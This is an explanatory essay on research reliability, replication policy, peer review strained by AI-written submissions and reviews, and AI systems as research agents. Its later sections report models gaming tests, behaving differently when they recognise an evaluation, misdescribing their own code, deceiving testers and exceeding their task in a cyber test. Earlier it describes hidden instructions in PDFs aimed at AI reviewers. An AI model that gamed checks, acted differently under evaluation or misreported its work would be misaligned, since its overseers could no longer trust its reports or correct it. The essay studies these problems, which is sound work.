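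In the period SCORE covered, data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Researchers tried to reproduce 143 papers and got at least approximately the same result for 74% and precisely the same result for 54%. They got at least approximately the same result for 91% of papers when they had both the data and the code, but for only 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Some of this gap may exist because careful scientists are more willing to share, so requiring careless ones to share might not produce the same success rate.

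More recent papers still have reproducibility problems. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes checks on 64 articles that a leading psychology journal published in 2024 and 2025. When the checkers started from each article's final dataset, about 58% of the articles were fully reproducible. When they started from the raw data, only 28% were, and 37% were not reproducible at all. Much of the hidden work evidently happens when researchers clean and select data, so a funder that asks only for the final dataset will miss it.

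Shared data also let other people try analyses that the original paper didn't report. For each of 100 SCORE papers, at least five analysts tested the same question on the same data, each in whatever way they thought best. About 74% of their analyses led to the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite.

The NIH's data-sharing policy makes it possible to catch errors and some fraud, but it can't replace replication, because reanalyzing the same data will reproduce a result that arose by chance and may reproduce a fabricated one.

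### Registered reports

With a registered report, a journal reviews the question and methods before the scientist collects the data, and agrees to publish the paper whatever the result. This exposes unreported changes to the analysis, much as trial registration does. It also removes most of the incentive to overstate, because publication no longer depends on a striking result. Journals developed the format, but some funders have taken part. In 2017, for example, the Children's Tumor Foundation arranged with PLOS ONE to combine its grant review with the journal's review of the study plan.

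In a 2021 study, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Part of the difference arises because more than half of the registered reports were replications, which scientists often attempt because they doubt the original. But among the reports that tested new hypotheses, the rate was still only 50%. Scientists may also choose the format for ideas they expect to fail. Separating these explanations would take a randomized trial, but psychologists are unlikely to guess right 96% of the time, so selective reporting probably accounts for much of the gap.

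Registered reports suit studies that test a definite hypothesis, so they would have done little for Brock, who went to the hot springs to see what lived there.

### Paying for replication

All these rules call for scientists to reveal more about their own work. A replication by someone else can show whether a result depends on something the paper left out, such as an unusual batch of cells or a choice the scientists made.

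The Dutch Research Council was the first national funder to offer grants for replication, as Bruine, Hillebrink and Man (2026) recount in *How Research Funders Can Support Replication*. Its pilot began in 2016 with €3 million over three years to replicate influential studies that other scientists or policy-makers relied on. The grants paid for reanalysing existing data and for collecting new data.

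In 2024, the NIH started a small program that let scientists with certain NIH awards request that a contract laboratory repeat one of their preclinical studies (work in cells or animals). The Good Science Project's *A Tentative Venture into Replication at NIH* objected that the $50,000 limit might be too low and that the program in effect let scientists replicate only their own work, because applicants had to supply the protocols and materials.

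This design brings back adverse selection. Scientists who doubt their own results have little reason to volunteer them, so the success rate would be a poor guide to NIH research in general. The laboratory also gives the agency only anonymized, aggregated results. This may reassure applicants, but it prevents the NIH from using a failed replication to judge a later application. By May 2026 the contractor had completed eight replications.

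The R3PEATS proposal of that month, submitted to an NIH advisory council for approval, is much larger, at about $162 million over five years. Four replication centers would receive $74 million, and the rest would go to testing incentives, training and coordination. Outside experts would choose most of the studies to replicate. At about $32 million a year, the program would cost less than 0.1% of the agency's budget. Choosing important studies makes sense if the aim is to avoid a bad clinical trial, but the NIH would need a random sample to estimate how often the research it funds is wrong.

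The agency has also tried to make replication more rewarding. It offered $850,000 in prizes for ideas and examples, and its director has proposed a journal for replications and null results, as Cobb reports. Reason's *The NIH plan to strengthen ‘replication and reproducibility’ will not check anything* (2026) dismisses the agency's efforts and mocks it for asking grantees whether it should audit them. The title is an overstatement if R3PEATS goes ahead, since the centers would check some results. But most of what the NIH had done by late 2026 encouraged scientists to check each other and gave the agency little new information.

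### Why so few studies are replicated

Replication is slow and expensive. SCORE had 1,500 eligible papers, but its teams started work on 198 and finished 164. The cancer project planned to repeat 193 experiments and completed 50. The original papers described none of the 193 in enough detail to repeat without asking the authors, and for about a third of the experiments the authors were unhelpful or did not reply.

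A scientist who spends two years on a replication gains little from it. If the result holds up, the original author keeps the credit, and if it fails, the replicator may have antagonized someone who reviews grants. Public funders have a good reason to pay for replications because everyone else in the field benefits from knowing whether the result holds up.

A funder could afford more replications. At $50,000 each, 1,000 a year would cost $50 million, or roughly 0.1% of the NIH's budget, though many studies would cost far more to repeat. Replicating that many randomly chosen studies would measure reliability well, but it would do much less to deter individual carelessness, because a failed replication, like a failed project, is poor evidence of fault. If, for illustration, one study in five were careless, and careless studies failed to replicate 70% of the time and careful ones 30%, only about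 37% of failures would come from careless studies.

Scientists also disagree about what counts as a replication. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behavior that showed people material about President Obama. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' country. If the result differs, the original author can always say that the replicator changed something essential, and will sometimes be right. A successful replication can also mislead, because both studies may use the same faulty measure.

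A funder should not aim for every result to replicate. If exploratory research in a field never produced a false lead, its researchers would probably be taking too few risks. A much higher standard is reasonable before a hospital changes its treatment. Tyner and colleagues conclude that the real problem is overconfidence in published claims.

### The gold standard order

On May 23, 2025, President Trump made reproducibility a matter of federal policy by executive order. *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025) defines gold standard science as reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, collaborative, skeptical of its own assumptions, built around hypotheses that evidence could refute, subject to unbiased peer review, accepting of negative results, and free of conflicts of interest.

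The order mainly governs how federal agencies produce and use science. For example, agencies must generally publish the data and models behind influential findings, which exposes choices that officials could previously keep private. The order reached funded scientists through agency policies and the August 2025 order on grants.

NIH's *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025) set out how the agency would comply. Much of the plan lists policies NIH already had, including those on rigor, data sharing and trial reporting. The newer steps followed in 2026, with a replication initiative in April, the R3PEATS proposal in May and, in September, an experimental tool that links a paper to related evidence.

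Supporters see the order as overdue. *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, from the free-market think tank CEI, calls it a "sea-change in national policy". The order's principles are close to what reformers in science had wanted for years, and the replication studies support the claim that something was wrong.

Critics of the executive order "Restoring Gold Standard Science" object mostly to who enforces its standards. The order assigns alleged violations to a senior appointee, who may consult scientific experts but need not, and allows no other process unless the law requires one. It also revoked 2021 arrangements under which a senior career employee led each agency's work on scientific integrity. Barbati-Dajches (2025), in *Trump’s Executive Order Puts Science Under the Thumb of Politics*, calls the order a smoke screen for a political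 agenda. FABBS's *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025) says the decline in public trust in scientists is more complicated than the order suggests.

The critics have the better argument on enforcement, because the principles leave so much room for choice. The same set of papers could look mostly sound or mostly unsound depending on which of SCORE's 13 definitions is used. Even "reproducible" means getting the same answer from the same data in SCORE, but reaching consistent results through several different methods in the NIH plan. Most studies have never been tested in either sense, so an appointee who dislikes a finding can nearly always say it falls short while leaving equally untested findings alone. An agency could reduce the suspicion of selective enforcement by setting the test in advance and giving the judgment to an independent body, as the EPA and the car makers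 did with the Health Effects Institute.

Other proposals have made critics more suspicious. In September 2026, Mogensen described in *Scientific American* reported plans for a committee that would sign off on NIH grants and include the White House budget director. Such a committee would give officials more control but no new information about whether the research is reliable. In *The Economic Case for the Scientific Integrity Act Is More Urgent Than Ever*, Reed (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have interfered with federal science, and urges the Congress that meets in January 2027 to protect it by law.

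## What happens to peer review when submissions multiply and AI writes them?

Even the reforms that followed the replication studies depend on scientists reading each other's work. The shortage of readers is most visible in machine learning, where researchers adopted AI tools early and publish mostly at large conferences that review every paper on a fixed schedule.

### How fast are submissions growing?

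Submissions to two of the largest conferences, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), have roughly quadrupled in three years. A small workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, has grown even faster.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | 6,538 | 9,473 | 12,107 | 24,661 |
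| ICLR | about 4,900 | about 7,200 | 11,603 | 19,525 |
| Interpretability workshop | – | 143 | 320 | 801 |

The 2026 conference totals come from ICML (2026) and ICLR (2026). ICML's earlier totals come from a forum thread, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?* (2025). *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) gives ICLR's 2025 total and the growth rates behind the two estimates. The workshop's figures come from *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026), written by the workshop's chairs. The conferences don't all count papers in the same way, so the growth rates are approximate.

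Other conferences report similar growth. AAAI, a general AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). Submissions to NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025 (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025).

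AI tools explain only part of this growth. ICLR points out that much of it came before the tools could do much research, when the field was attracting more people. But individuals also seem to be writing more. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of workshop papers with a single author rose from 9% to 24%, and the share from people who were first author on several papers rose from 6% to 19%. According to a comment under Arditi and colleagues' post, single-author submissions to the journal TMLR rose 13-fold in a year.

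Funders face the same problem. NIH (2025) found evidence that AI tools had let lead investigators submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. Applications for the European Commission's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships rose from 8,039 in 2023 to 17,058 in 2025. AI may account for only part of that rise, since scientists also apply more widely when other money is scarce.

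### Three reviews for every paper

If each paper needs three reviews, the average author has to write three reviews for every solo paper submitted. A field that grows by attracting people can handle the extra submissions, because the newcomers eventually become reviewers. The load per person increases only when output per person does. If AI lets each author write ten papers a year instead of one, each must write thirty reviews a year, which takes three full working weeks at four hours a review.

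Coauthors can share the reviewing, but a solo paper needs as many reviews as a paper with ten authors and adds at most one reviewer. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. If the other 80% had to supply three reviews for every submission, their authors would have to write 3.75 reviews for each of their own papers.

So far conferences have coped mainly by recruiting more reviewers. ICLR obtained 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers in 2026, or about four each. AAAI needed more than 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as the year before. A committee that triples in a year has to include many people with little experience, so the strain may lead to worse reviews rather than missing ones.

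### Two committees, one paper

Conference review was unreliable well before AI could write papers. In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two separate committees judge the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted only about 37 papers, so each rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. If both had chosen papers at random at the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%.

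NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%. By then the conference was more than five times as large, so growth alone had not made decisions noticeably less consistent. But the experiment took place before AI-written papers and reviews were common.

Inconsistent decisions also reward people for submitting more. Suppose a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance. If decisions are independent, an author who submits five lightly reworded versions has a 41% chance of getting at least one accepted. AAAI now lists this practice as an ethics violation and describes the versions as "multiple lottery tickets". Before AI, rewriting a paper five times took long enough to discourage most people.

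### When polish costs nothing

Reviewers used to get some evidence of how careful the research was from how well the paper was written. Clear prose, tidy figures and complete references took time, and authors who made that effort had often been careful with their experiments too.

Suppose that 30% of papers report careful work, and that 80% of careful papers are well written but only 20% of careless ones are. A well-written paper then has a 63% chance of being careful. If AI raises the well-written share to 95% of careful papers and 90% of careless ones, that chance falls to 31%, barely above the 30% for a paper picked at random. The contest model of grant applications relied on a similar signal, since good ideas took less work to write up than poor ones.

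This signal appears to have weakened. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used AI-text detection on abstracts to estimate when scientists began writing with AI. After they began, these scientists posted about a third more papers on the preprint server arXiv and over 50% more on two other servers. More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication for papers written without AI, but a worse chance for papers written with it. The increase in output may partly reflect timing, because scientists with several papers to finish have more reason to start using AI.

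Losing good writing as a signal of quality has an advantage, because the signal was unfair to good scientists who wrote poorly in English. Arditi and colleagues note that AI helps these scientists most. But reviewers now have to read further to find out whether a paper is any good. The workshop's chairs, who are specialists in the subject, often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed.

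### How much do AI systems write, and does it get through?

The most detailed figures come from the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view rather than report experiments. In 2026 the track required people to write their papers themselves and allowed AI only for light editing. NeurIPS (2026) reports that the chairs checked compliance with Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a paper into passages of about 300 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI text. Pangram flagged every passage in 28% of papers, up from 8% the year before. Among papers from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT's release, most had no flagged passages and none had half or more flagged.

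A flagged passage may be only partly AI-written. When the chairs used passages of about 100 words, the share of papers with at least 90% of passages flagged fell from 43% to 13%. They rejected 178 of the 969 submissions without review and asked for proof, such as a version history, that another 123 had followed the rule.

The chairs cite a false-positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean about one wrongly flagged paper. But that rate measures how often the detector mistakes human writing for AI writing. The harder cases are papers edited with AI in ways the rule arguably allowed, and the chairs tested such uses on only ten text samples. ICLR (2025), by contrast, used detectors only to decide which papers to examine and acted only when people found concrete evidence of a violation.

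Some AI-written papers have passed review. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers produced by its AI Scientist system to an ICLR workshop whose organizers had agreed to the test. One scored well enough to be accepted, and the company withdrew it as planned. This was a modest achievement, because workshops accept a much larger share of their submissions than main conferences do, and people had picked the three papers from a larger set.

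In 2026, Pangram classified about 1% of the papers accepted by the main ICLR conference, or around 50 papers, as AI-generated, though people may have done much of the research behind them. Reviewers also missed invented references, an obvious warning sign, in at least 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, according to an analysis Jessica cites in *Machine learning research is not serious research*.

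Reviewers still catch much of the weak AI-written work. At the interpretability workshop, heavily AI-written papers were accepted much less often than the others, and over 90% of the papers chosen as highlights were mostly human-written. The research may have been worse, or reviewers may have disliked the style.

As AI gets better at research, reviewers will learn less about a paper's quality from whether AI wrote it. Mathematicians have already verified and praised an OpenAI model's counterexample to a longstanding conjecture of Paul Erdős. A conference that rejects papers solely because AI wrote the text will eventually reject a result like that.

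### Rationing submissions

The NIH responded in July 2025 by limiting each lead investigator to six applications a year, starting with the September 25 deadline. It also said it would not consider applications if AI had substantially developed them or any of their sections. If the NIH detects AI use after making an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, and it can withhold or end funding.

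The NIH says the limit affects relatively few investigators, so it stops the extreme cases but does little to reduce the total. A year later, the agency still had so many applications that its panels had to discuss a smaller share of them than usual. The limit also discourages weak applications, because each one uses up one of the six an investigator can submit. This restores a little of the signal lost when applications became easy to write, but only for investigators who would otherwise reach the limit.

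The ban on AI-developed applications is harder to enforce because it depends on where the ideas came from, and a detector can analyze only the text. It will probably miss a plan that a scientist took from an AI model and rewrote by hand, and it may flag an original idea that a scientist had AI write up.

Conferences and journals have tried several kinds of limit:

| Venue | Limit |
|---|---|
| AAAI 2027 | 10 papers per author |
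| ICLR 2027 | 20 papers per author, and one if no author is qualified to review |
| TMLR | An annual budget, from 2 solo papers to 9 papers with nine authors each |
| JPART, a public administration journal | 3 papers a year |

ICLR's limit of 20 will have little direct effect, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before. The limit on papers without a qualified reviewer matters more. At ICLR 2026, about 40% of such papers came from authors who had submitted several of them. ICLR rejected a quarter of these papers without review, and accepted those that went to full review at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. But ICLR says many were excellent, and the rule will also restrict newcomers and scientists from other fields.

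It also gives people a reason to add a qualified reviewer as an author who did none of the work. TMLR's submission budget handles this better. A solo paper uses half of its author's annual budget, while a paper with nine authors uses a ninth of each author's. Someone who puts their name on a stranger's paper therefore gives up part of their own budget. TMLR also doubles the budget of active reviewers.

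Like a limit, a fee can reduce submissions. The 2026 joint meeting of two other AI conferences, IJCAI and ECAI, charged $100 a paper but waived the fee for papers whose authors had submitted nothing else, and promised the money to the reviewing community. The waiver is important because $100 is little to a well-funded laboratory but might be more than a student in a poor country can pay.

These limits are recent, and there is little evidence yet of what they achieve. ICLR also relies on embarrassment by publishing every submission, including rejected ones, with its authors' names after the decisions.

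### Making authors review

Conferences increasingly require authors to review. AAAI expects all qualified authors to be available as reviewers, and ICML generally requires anyone with four or more submissions to review. This produces enough reviews, but it also creates moral hazard. Someone who reviews only to get their own paper considered has an incentive to finish quickly, and the quickest way is to ask an AI model to write the review.

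ICML therefore tested whether reviewers who had agreed not to use AI kept to that agreement. Its 2026 rules let some reviewers use AI to understand papers and polish their reviews, and banned it entirely for others, all of whom had accepted the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organizers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF telling any AI model that read it to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases from a list of 170,000, so a human reviewer would almost never use both by chance.

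ICML caught 506 reviewers who had broken the ban, in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. It rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers. The true number of violations was probably much higher, because the trick mostly catches people who paste in the whole PDF and copy out the answer, and it became public early in the review period. By comparison, Pangram flagged the entire text of 17% of reviews at the interpretability workshop.

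Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly accusing even one reviewer at 1 in 10,000, so this is much better evidence than a detector's result based on writing style. The penalty also fell on coauthors who had done nothing wrong. That seems harsh, though it gives authors a reason to choose a dependable colleague as their paper's reviewer. But ICML punished only the broken promise, so a careless review written entirely by hand would have gone unpunished.

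ICLR focused more on review quality. It ran two detectors on every review and told the senior reviewers in charge of each paper which reviews both detectors flagged as entirely AI-written. The senior reviewers could take this into account when deciding whether a review was poor. ICLR removes people from its reviewer pool if they repeatedly write poor reviews.

### Trials of AI reviewers

The NIH prohibits its reviewers from using generative AI for their critiques. Other organizations have tried giving AI an official role.

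In the ICLR 2025 trial, people reviewed the papers and AI commented on their reviews. Thakkar and colleagues built a system of five AI models that checked reviews for vague criticism, questions the paper had already answered, and rude remarks. They randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback. The feedback cost about 50 cents per review, and only the reviewer and the organizers could see it. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their review, compared with 9% in the control group.

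Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Those 100 came from reviewers who had followed most of the advice, so the average benefit was smaller. Authors' replies were about 6% longer when reviewers had been selected for feedback. Acceptance rates were 32.3% for papers with feedback and 30.8% for those without, a difference that chance could explain.

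The trial shows that AI can get people to write more specific reviews, but not that the reviews became more accurate. The system rarely pointed out misunderstandings, because its designers let it do so only when it could quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong.

AAAI went further in 2026 and gave every paper that reached full review one labeled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system, which could run code and search the web, examined each paper in five stages, then criticized and revised its draft review. It reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day for under $1 each. The reviews contained no scores, and people made all the decisions.

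Biswas and colleagues then collected 5,834 survey responses. On a scale from −2 to +2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for finding technical errors and 0.48 higher for thoroughness. They rated the AI reviews worse for dwelling on minor issues and for containing technical errors of their own. In written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgment of a paper's novelty and importance. Among committee members, 47% thought the AI review had found problems that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% thought it had missed things a person would have noticed. Only 14% said the AI review changed their view of the paper.

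The survey was voluntary, and authors were more favorable than reviewers, perhaps because an AI review could not reject their paper. Biswas and colleagues also ran a more direct test, in which an AI model planted 783 errors in published papers. The review system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single AI model with a simple prompt. It found 76% of errors in technical correctness but only 45% of errors about a paper's significance. A second AI model judged whether the review system had found each error. The test doesn't measure how many false complaints the system made about sound papers.

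AAAI is continuing the trial for its 2027 meeting, but reviewers will now see the AI review only after they submit their own, so it can't influence what they write first. AI will also summarize reviewers' discussions for the people who make decisions.

### What could go wrong?

AI reviewers may all make the same mistakes. The AAAI system missed 36% of the planted errors. If three reviewers each missed 36% of errors independently, all three would miss a given error about 5% of the time. Three copies of one model might all miss it nearly 36% of the time, and their agreement would look reassuring. Human reviewers share blind spots too, as the replication studies showed, but they have different training and different rivals.

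AI-written reviews may also favor text written by AI. At the interpretability workshop, they gave heavily AI-written papers an average score of 3.82, while human reviews gave them 3.08. For the 24 such papers that received both kinds of review, the gap was 1.38 points. An analysis of ICLR 2026 described in Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) seems to show the opposite, because AI reviews scored AI-generated papers about a point lower than human-written papers.

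Both findings can be true, since AI reviews may correctly score AI-written papers lower on average and still score them more leniently than people do. The workshop's gap might also have little to do with AI, if reviewers who don't make the effort to write their own reviews also tend to give generous scores. A fair test would have a person and an AI model each write up the same research, then assign reviewers to the versions at random.

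Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers. ICML's hidden instructions worked on most models over 80% of the time in tests, and an author could hide a request for praise in the same way. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding such requests in 17 preprints. AAAI now treats them as an ethics violation, and software can look for hidden text. It is much harder to stop authors from running their paper through a similar AI reviewer and revising it until the complaints stop. This improves the paper when the complaints are about real errors, but revisions that address complaints about style only make a favorable review more likely.

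### The case for using them anyway

An AI reviewer doesn't have to be very good to be worth using, because a second human committee would reject half of the papers the first accepted. An AI review costs a dollar, while a human review takes hours. And unlike a human reviewer who competes with the author, the AI gains nothing from rejecting a paper.

The case for AI review is strongest for finding errors. If an AI review flags the third step of a proof, a human reviewer can check that step in a few minutes. A false alarm wastes only those few minutes, and a correct one may keep the committee from accepting a false result. Reviewers can't check a judgment that a paper is unimportant in this way, and the AAAI system was also worst at judging importance. This suggests using AI to look for mistakes in every paper and keeping human reviewers' limited time for deciding which papers matter.

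NeurIPS's experiment with two committees could help test this, but if both committees read the same AI review, they would probably agree more often even if the review were wrong. A conference could avoid this problem by planting known errors in some papers, with the authors' permission, and giving AI reviews to only one committee. It could then see which committee caught more of the errors.

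## How does an AI research system differ from a funded scientist?

Funders can leave scientists largely alone because a scientist who fakes data risks losing a job, future grants and the respect of colleagues. An AI research system has no salary or career to lose, and the copy that did the work usually stops running when the task ends. But it is often easy to make an AI system repeat a project a hundred times with no memory of the earlier attempts, which nobody can do with a scientist.

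### Careers, penalties and reputations

Principals usually control agents through incentives, monitoring and the threat of punishment. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that any of these will carry over easily to AI. Performance pay works only on an agent that wants money. A developer could build a system that cared about its own resources, but this would create the conflict of interest that the funder wanted to avoid. A system that valued its freedom would also have a reason to resist being shut down.

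In the earlier monitoring game, the funder had to monitor only 20% of grants because scientists lost so much if caught. If an agent loses nothing when caught, the funder has to monitor everything.

Training is the nearest thing to punishment for an AI system. The developer scores the system's behavior and adjusts the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Unlike a fine, which deters a scientist who expects it, training changes the system whether or not it expects or minds a low score. But training discourages only the cheating that the scoring process detects, so a system may learn to cheat in ways that the process misses instead of learning to stop.

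Legal penalties for an AI system's work have to fall on people and companies. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) analyzes the liability that can arise when people delegate work to AI. The threat of lawsuits and lost customers may not deter a model, but it gives the company a reason to train its models well, as long as outsiders can recognize bad work.

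AI models have reputations of a sort. In *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) treat benchmark scores as a form of certification, but warn that they may be a poor guide to real work. Because many copies of a model can work at once, a funder could learn its error rate in a week, whereas a scientist may take decades to build a comparable record. But the record applies to one version of the model, and the next version may behave quite differently.

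### Copies with the same fault

AI research systems, like AI reviewers, may all make the same mistakes. If a model mishandles missing values and a hundred copies of it analyze a hundred datasets, all hundred analyses may contain the same error.

Using different models has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. Using one model's answers to grade the others inflated the scores of weaker models, because mistakes they shared with the grading model counted as correct.

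In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found the same problem in newer models. They asked AI judges which of two answers was better and measured how often the judges' errors coincided. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
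|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 leading models from different companies | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| 6 leading models, including those 3 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90% |
| 5 small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 71% |
| All 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

The three leading models were each wrong about 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, a second model would be wrong on 8% of the items the first got wrong, but the measured correlation implies about 60%. At that correlation, a hundred judges would be worth fewer than two independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for nine judges from seven model families, and found that going beyond five judges added almost nothing.

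These studies didn't give people the same questions, so they don't show that AI systems are more alike than scientists are. But Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that different models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did.

A funder can get more independent evidence by mixing strong and weak models, because the two groups share few errors. But the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than the majority vote of the three best models alone. A funder should probably treat agreement among leading models as little more than one good opinion, unless it has measured their shared errors on cases where it knows the answer.

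### What the principal gains

A funder who sees only a scientist's paper can't tell whether the scientist ran twenty analyses and reported one. An AI system can record every analysis automatically, and its developer can often read the intermediate reasoning too. Kolt counts this among the few ways AI agents are easier to oversee than people.

Even with complete logs, people may not understand an AI system's decisions, because the logs can be too long for anyone to read and the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the decision. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracked the properties that make it possible to catch an AI system misbehaving. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

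A funder can easily run an AI system many times on the same task and see how often it goes wrong, which makes it easier to tell bad luck from bad conduct. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked the company's Claude Mythos 5 model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left its internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organizations. At that rate, a single run would have had about a 21% chance of revealing the behavior, and ten runs about a 90% chance.

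Rerunning an AI system's research is cheap only when the work happens on a computer. An experiment on mice needs new mice each time. Rerunning an analysis with the same model may also repeat the same mistake.

The funder can also change one condition and see whether the conclusion changes. For example, it could give the same drug trial data to two copies of a system, and tell one that the sponsor hopes the drug works and the other that the sponsor hopes it fails. If the two reach different conclusions, the funder has learned something about bias that it could hardly learn from one scientist, who would remember the first set of instructions when given the second.

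Finally, the developer can retrain a faulty system and correct every copy at once. But funders usually can't do this themselves, and retraining doesn't always work. Kolt cites *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to deceive and found that the deception persisted through safety training.

### Systems that recognize tests

A funder can learn about a system's real work from reruns and varied conditions only if the system behaves the same way when it thinks someone is testing it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice reports giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The same line barely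 affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

The result matters because the newest models look much more honest than their predecessors. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on peralice's wider benchmark, compared with about 30% for the next best model. Some of this improvement may be real, and some may come from models recognizing the test.

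Several developers' models now recognize tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that, within months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company says almost nothing about how this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

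AI models don't necessarily behave better in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and a false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

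This may also explain peralice's finding, since the added line described the benchmark as measuring behavior, which strongly hinted at what the testers wanted. If so, a funder could learn more by hiding a test's purpose than by hiding that it is a test. Test results could also make a system look better or worse than it is, so the funder still needs to compare them with real work.

### Inability, gaming and deception

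Bad research from an AI system can have at least three causes, and they call for different responses.

The system may be unable to do the work. On one dataset of safety judgments, the three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested averaged only 71% accuracy, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Some of the answers marked correct may be debatable, but stronger incentives wouldn't have made the models much better at the task. Kolt argues that AI agents often fail for lack of competence, while principal-agent theory mostly deals with motivation. This is closest to adverse selection, because the funder chose a system without knowing that it couldn't do the job.

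A capable system may instead pursue a measured target carelessly. When peralice asked Fable 5.2 to speed up a program under a flawed scoring system, it did an unusual amount of work outside the part the scorer timed and tuned its solution to the test cases. An AI research system that tunes an analysis to a benchmark does much the same thing. This most closely resembles moral hazard, because the principal sees the score but not how the system got it. The system may work very hard on the wrong thing, so the problem isn't laziness.

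*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on economic research showing that a principal who can measure only part of a job may do better to reward the measurable part less. A teacher paid by test scores will spend less time on creative problem-solving, so a flat salary may be better. By the same reasoning, a developer that can measure whether a result is striking, but not whether the analysis was careful, should be wary of rewarding striking results.

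The third cause is deliberate deception. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed cases of models fabricating information and hiding things from testers. Fable 5.2 also misdescribed its own code in peralice's tests. It said its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones they contained, and the difference materially affected what the code did. Its account at first convinced peralice that the grading software had made a mistake.

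Intent is as hard to establish here as in a misconduct case, since a false statement about code may be careless. Deception involves hidden action, like moral hazard, but it can also involve adverse selection if the system had unwanted goals before anyone gave it the task. Deception is worse for a funder than inability or gaming because it makes the evidence less reliable. A funder can discover inability by checking answers, and can often discover gaming by reading the logs, but a deceptive system may have written the logs to mislead.

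### Gaps in the contract

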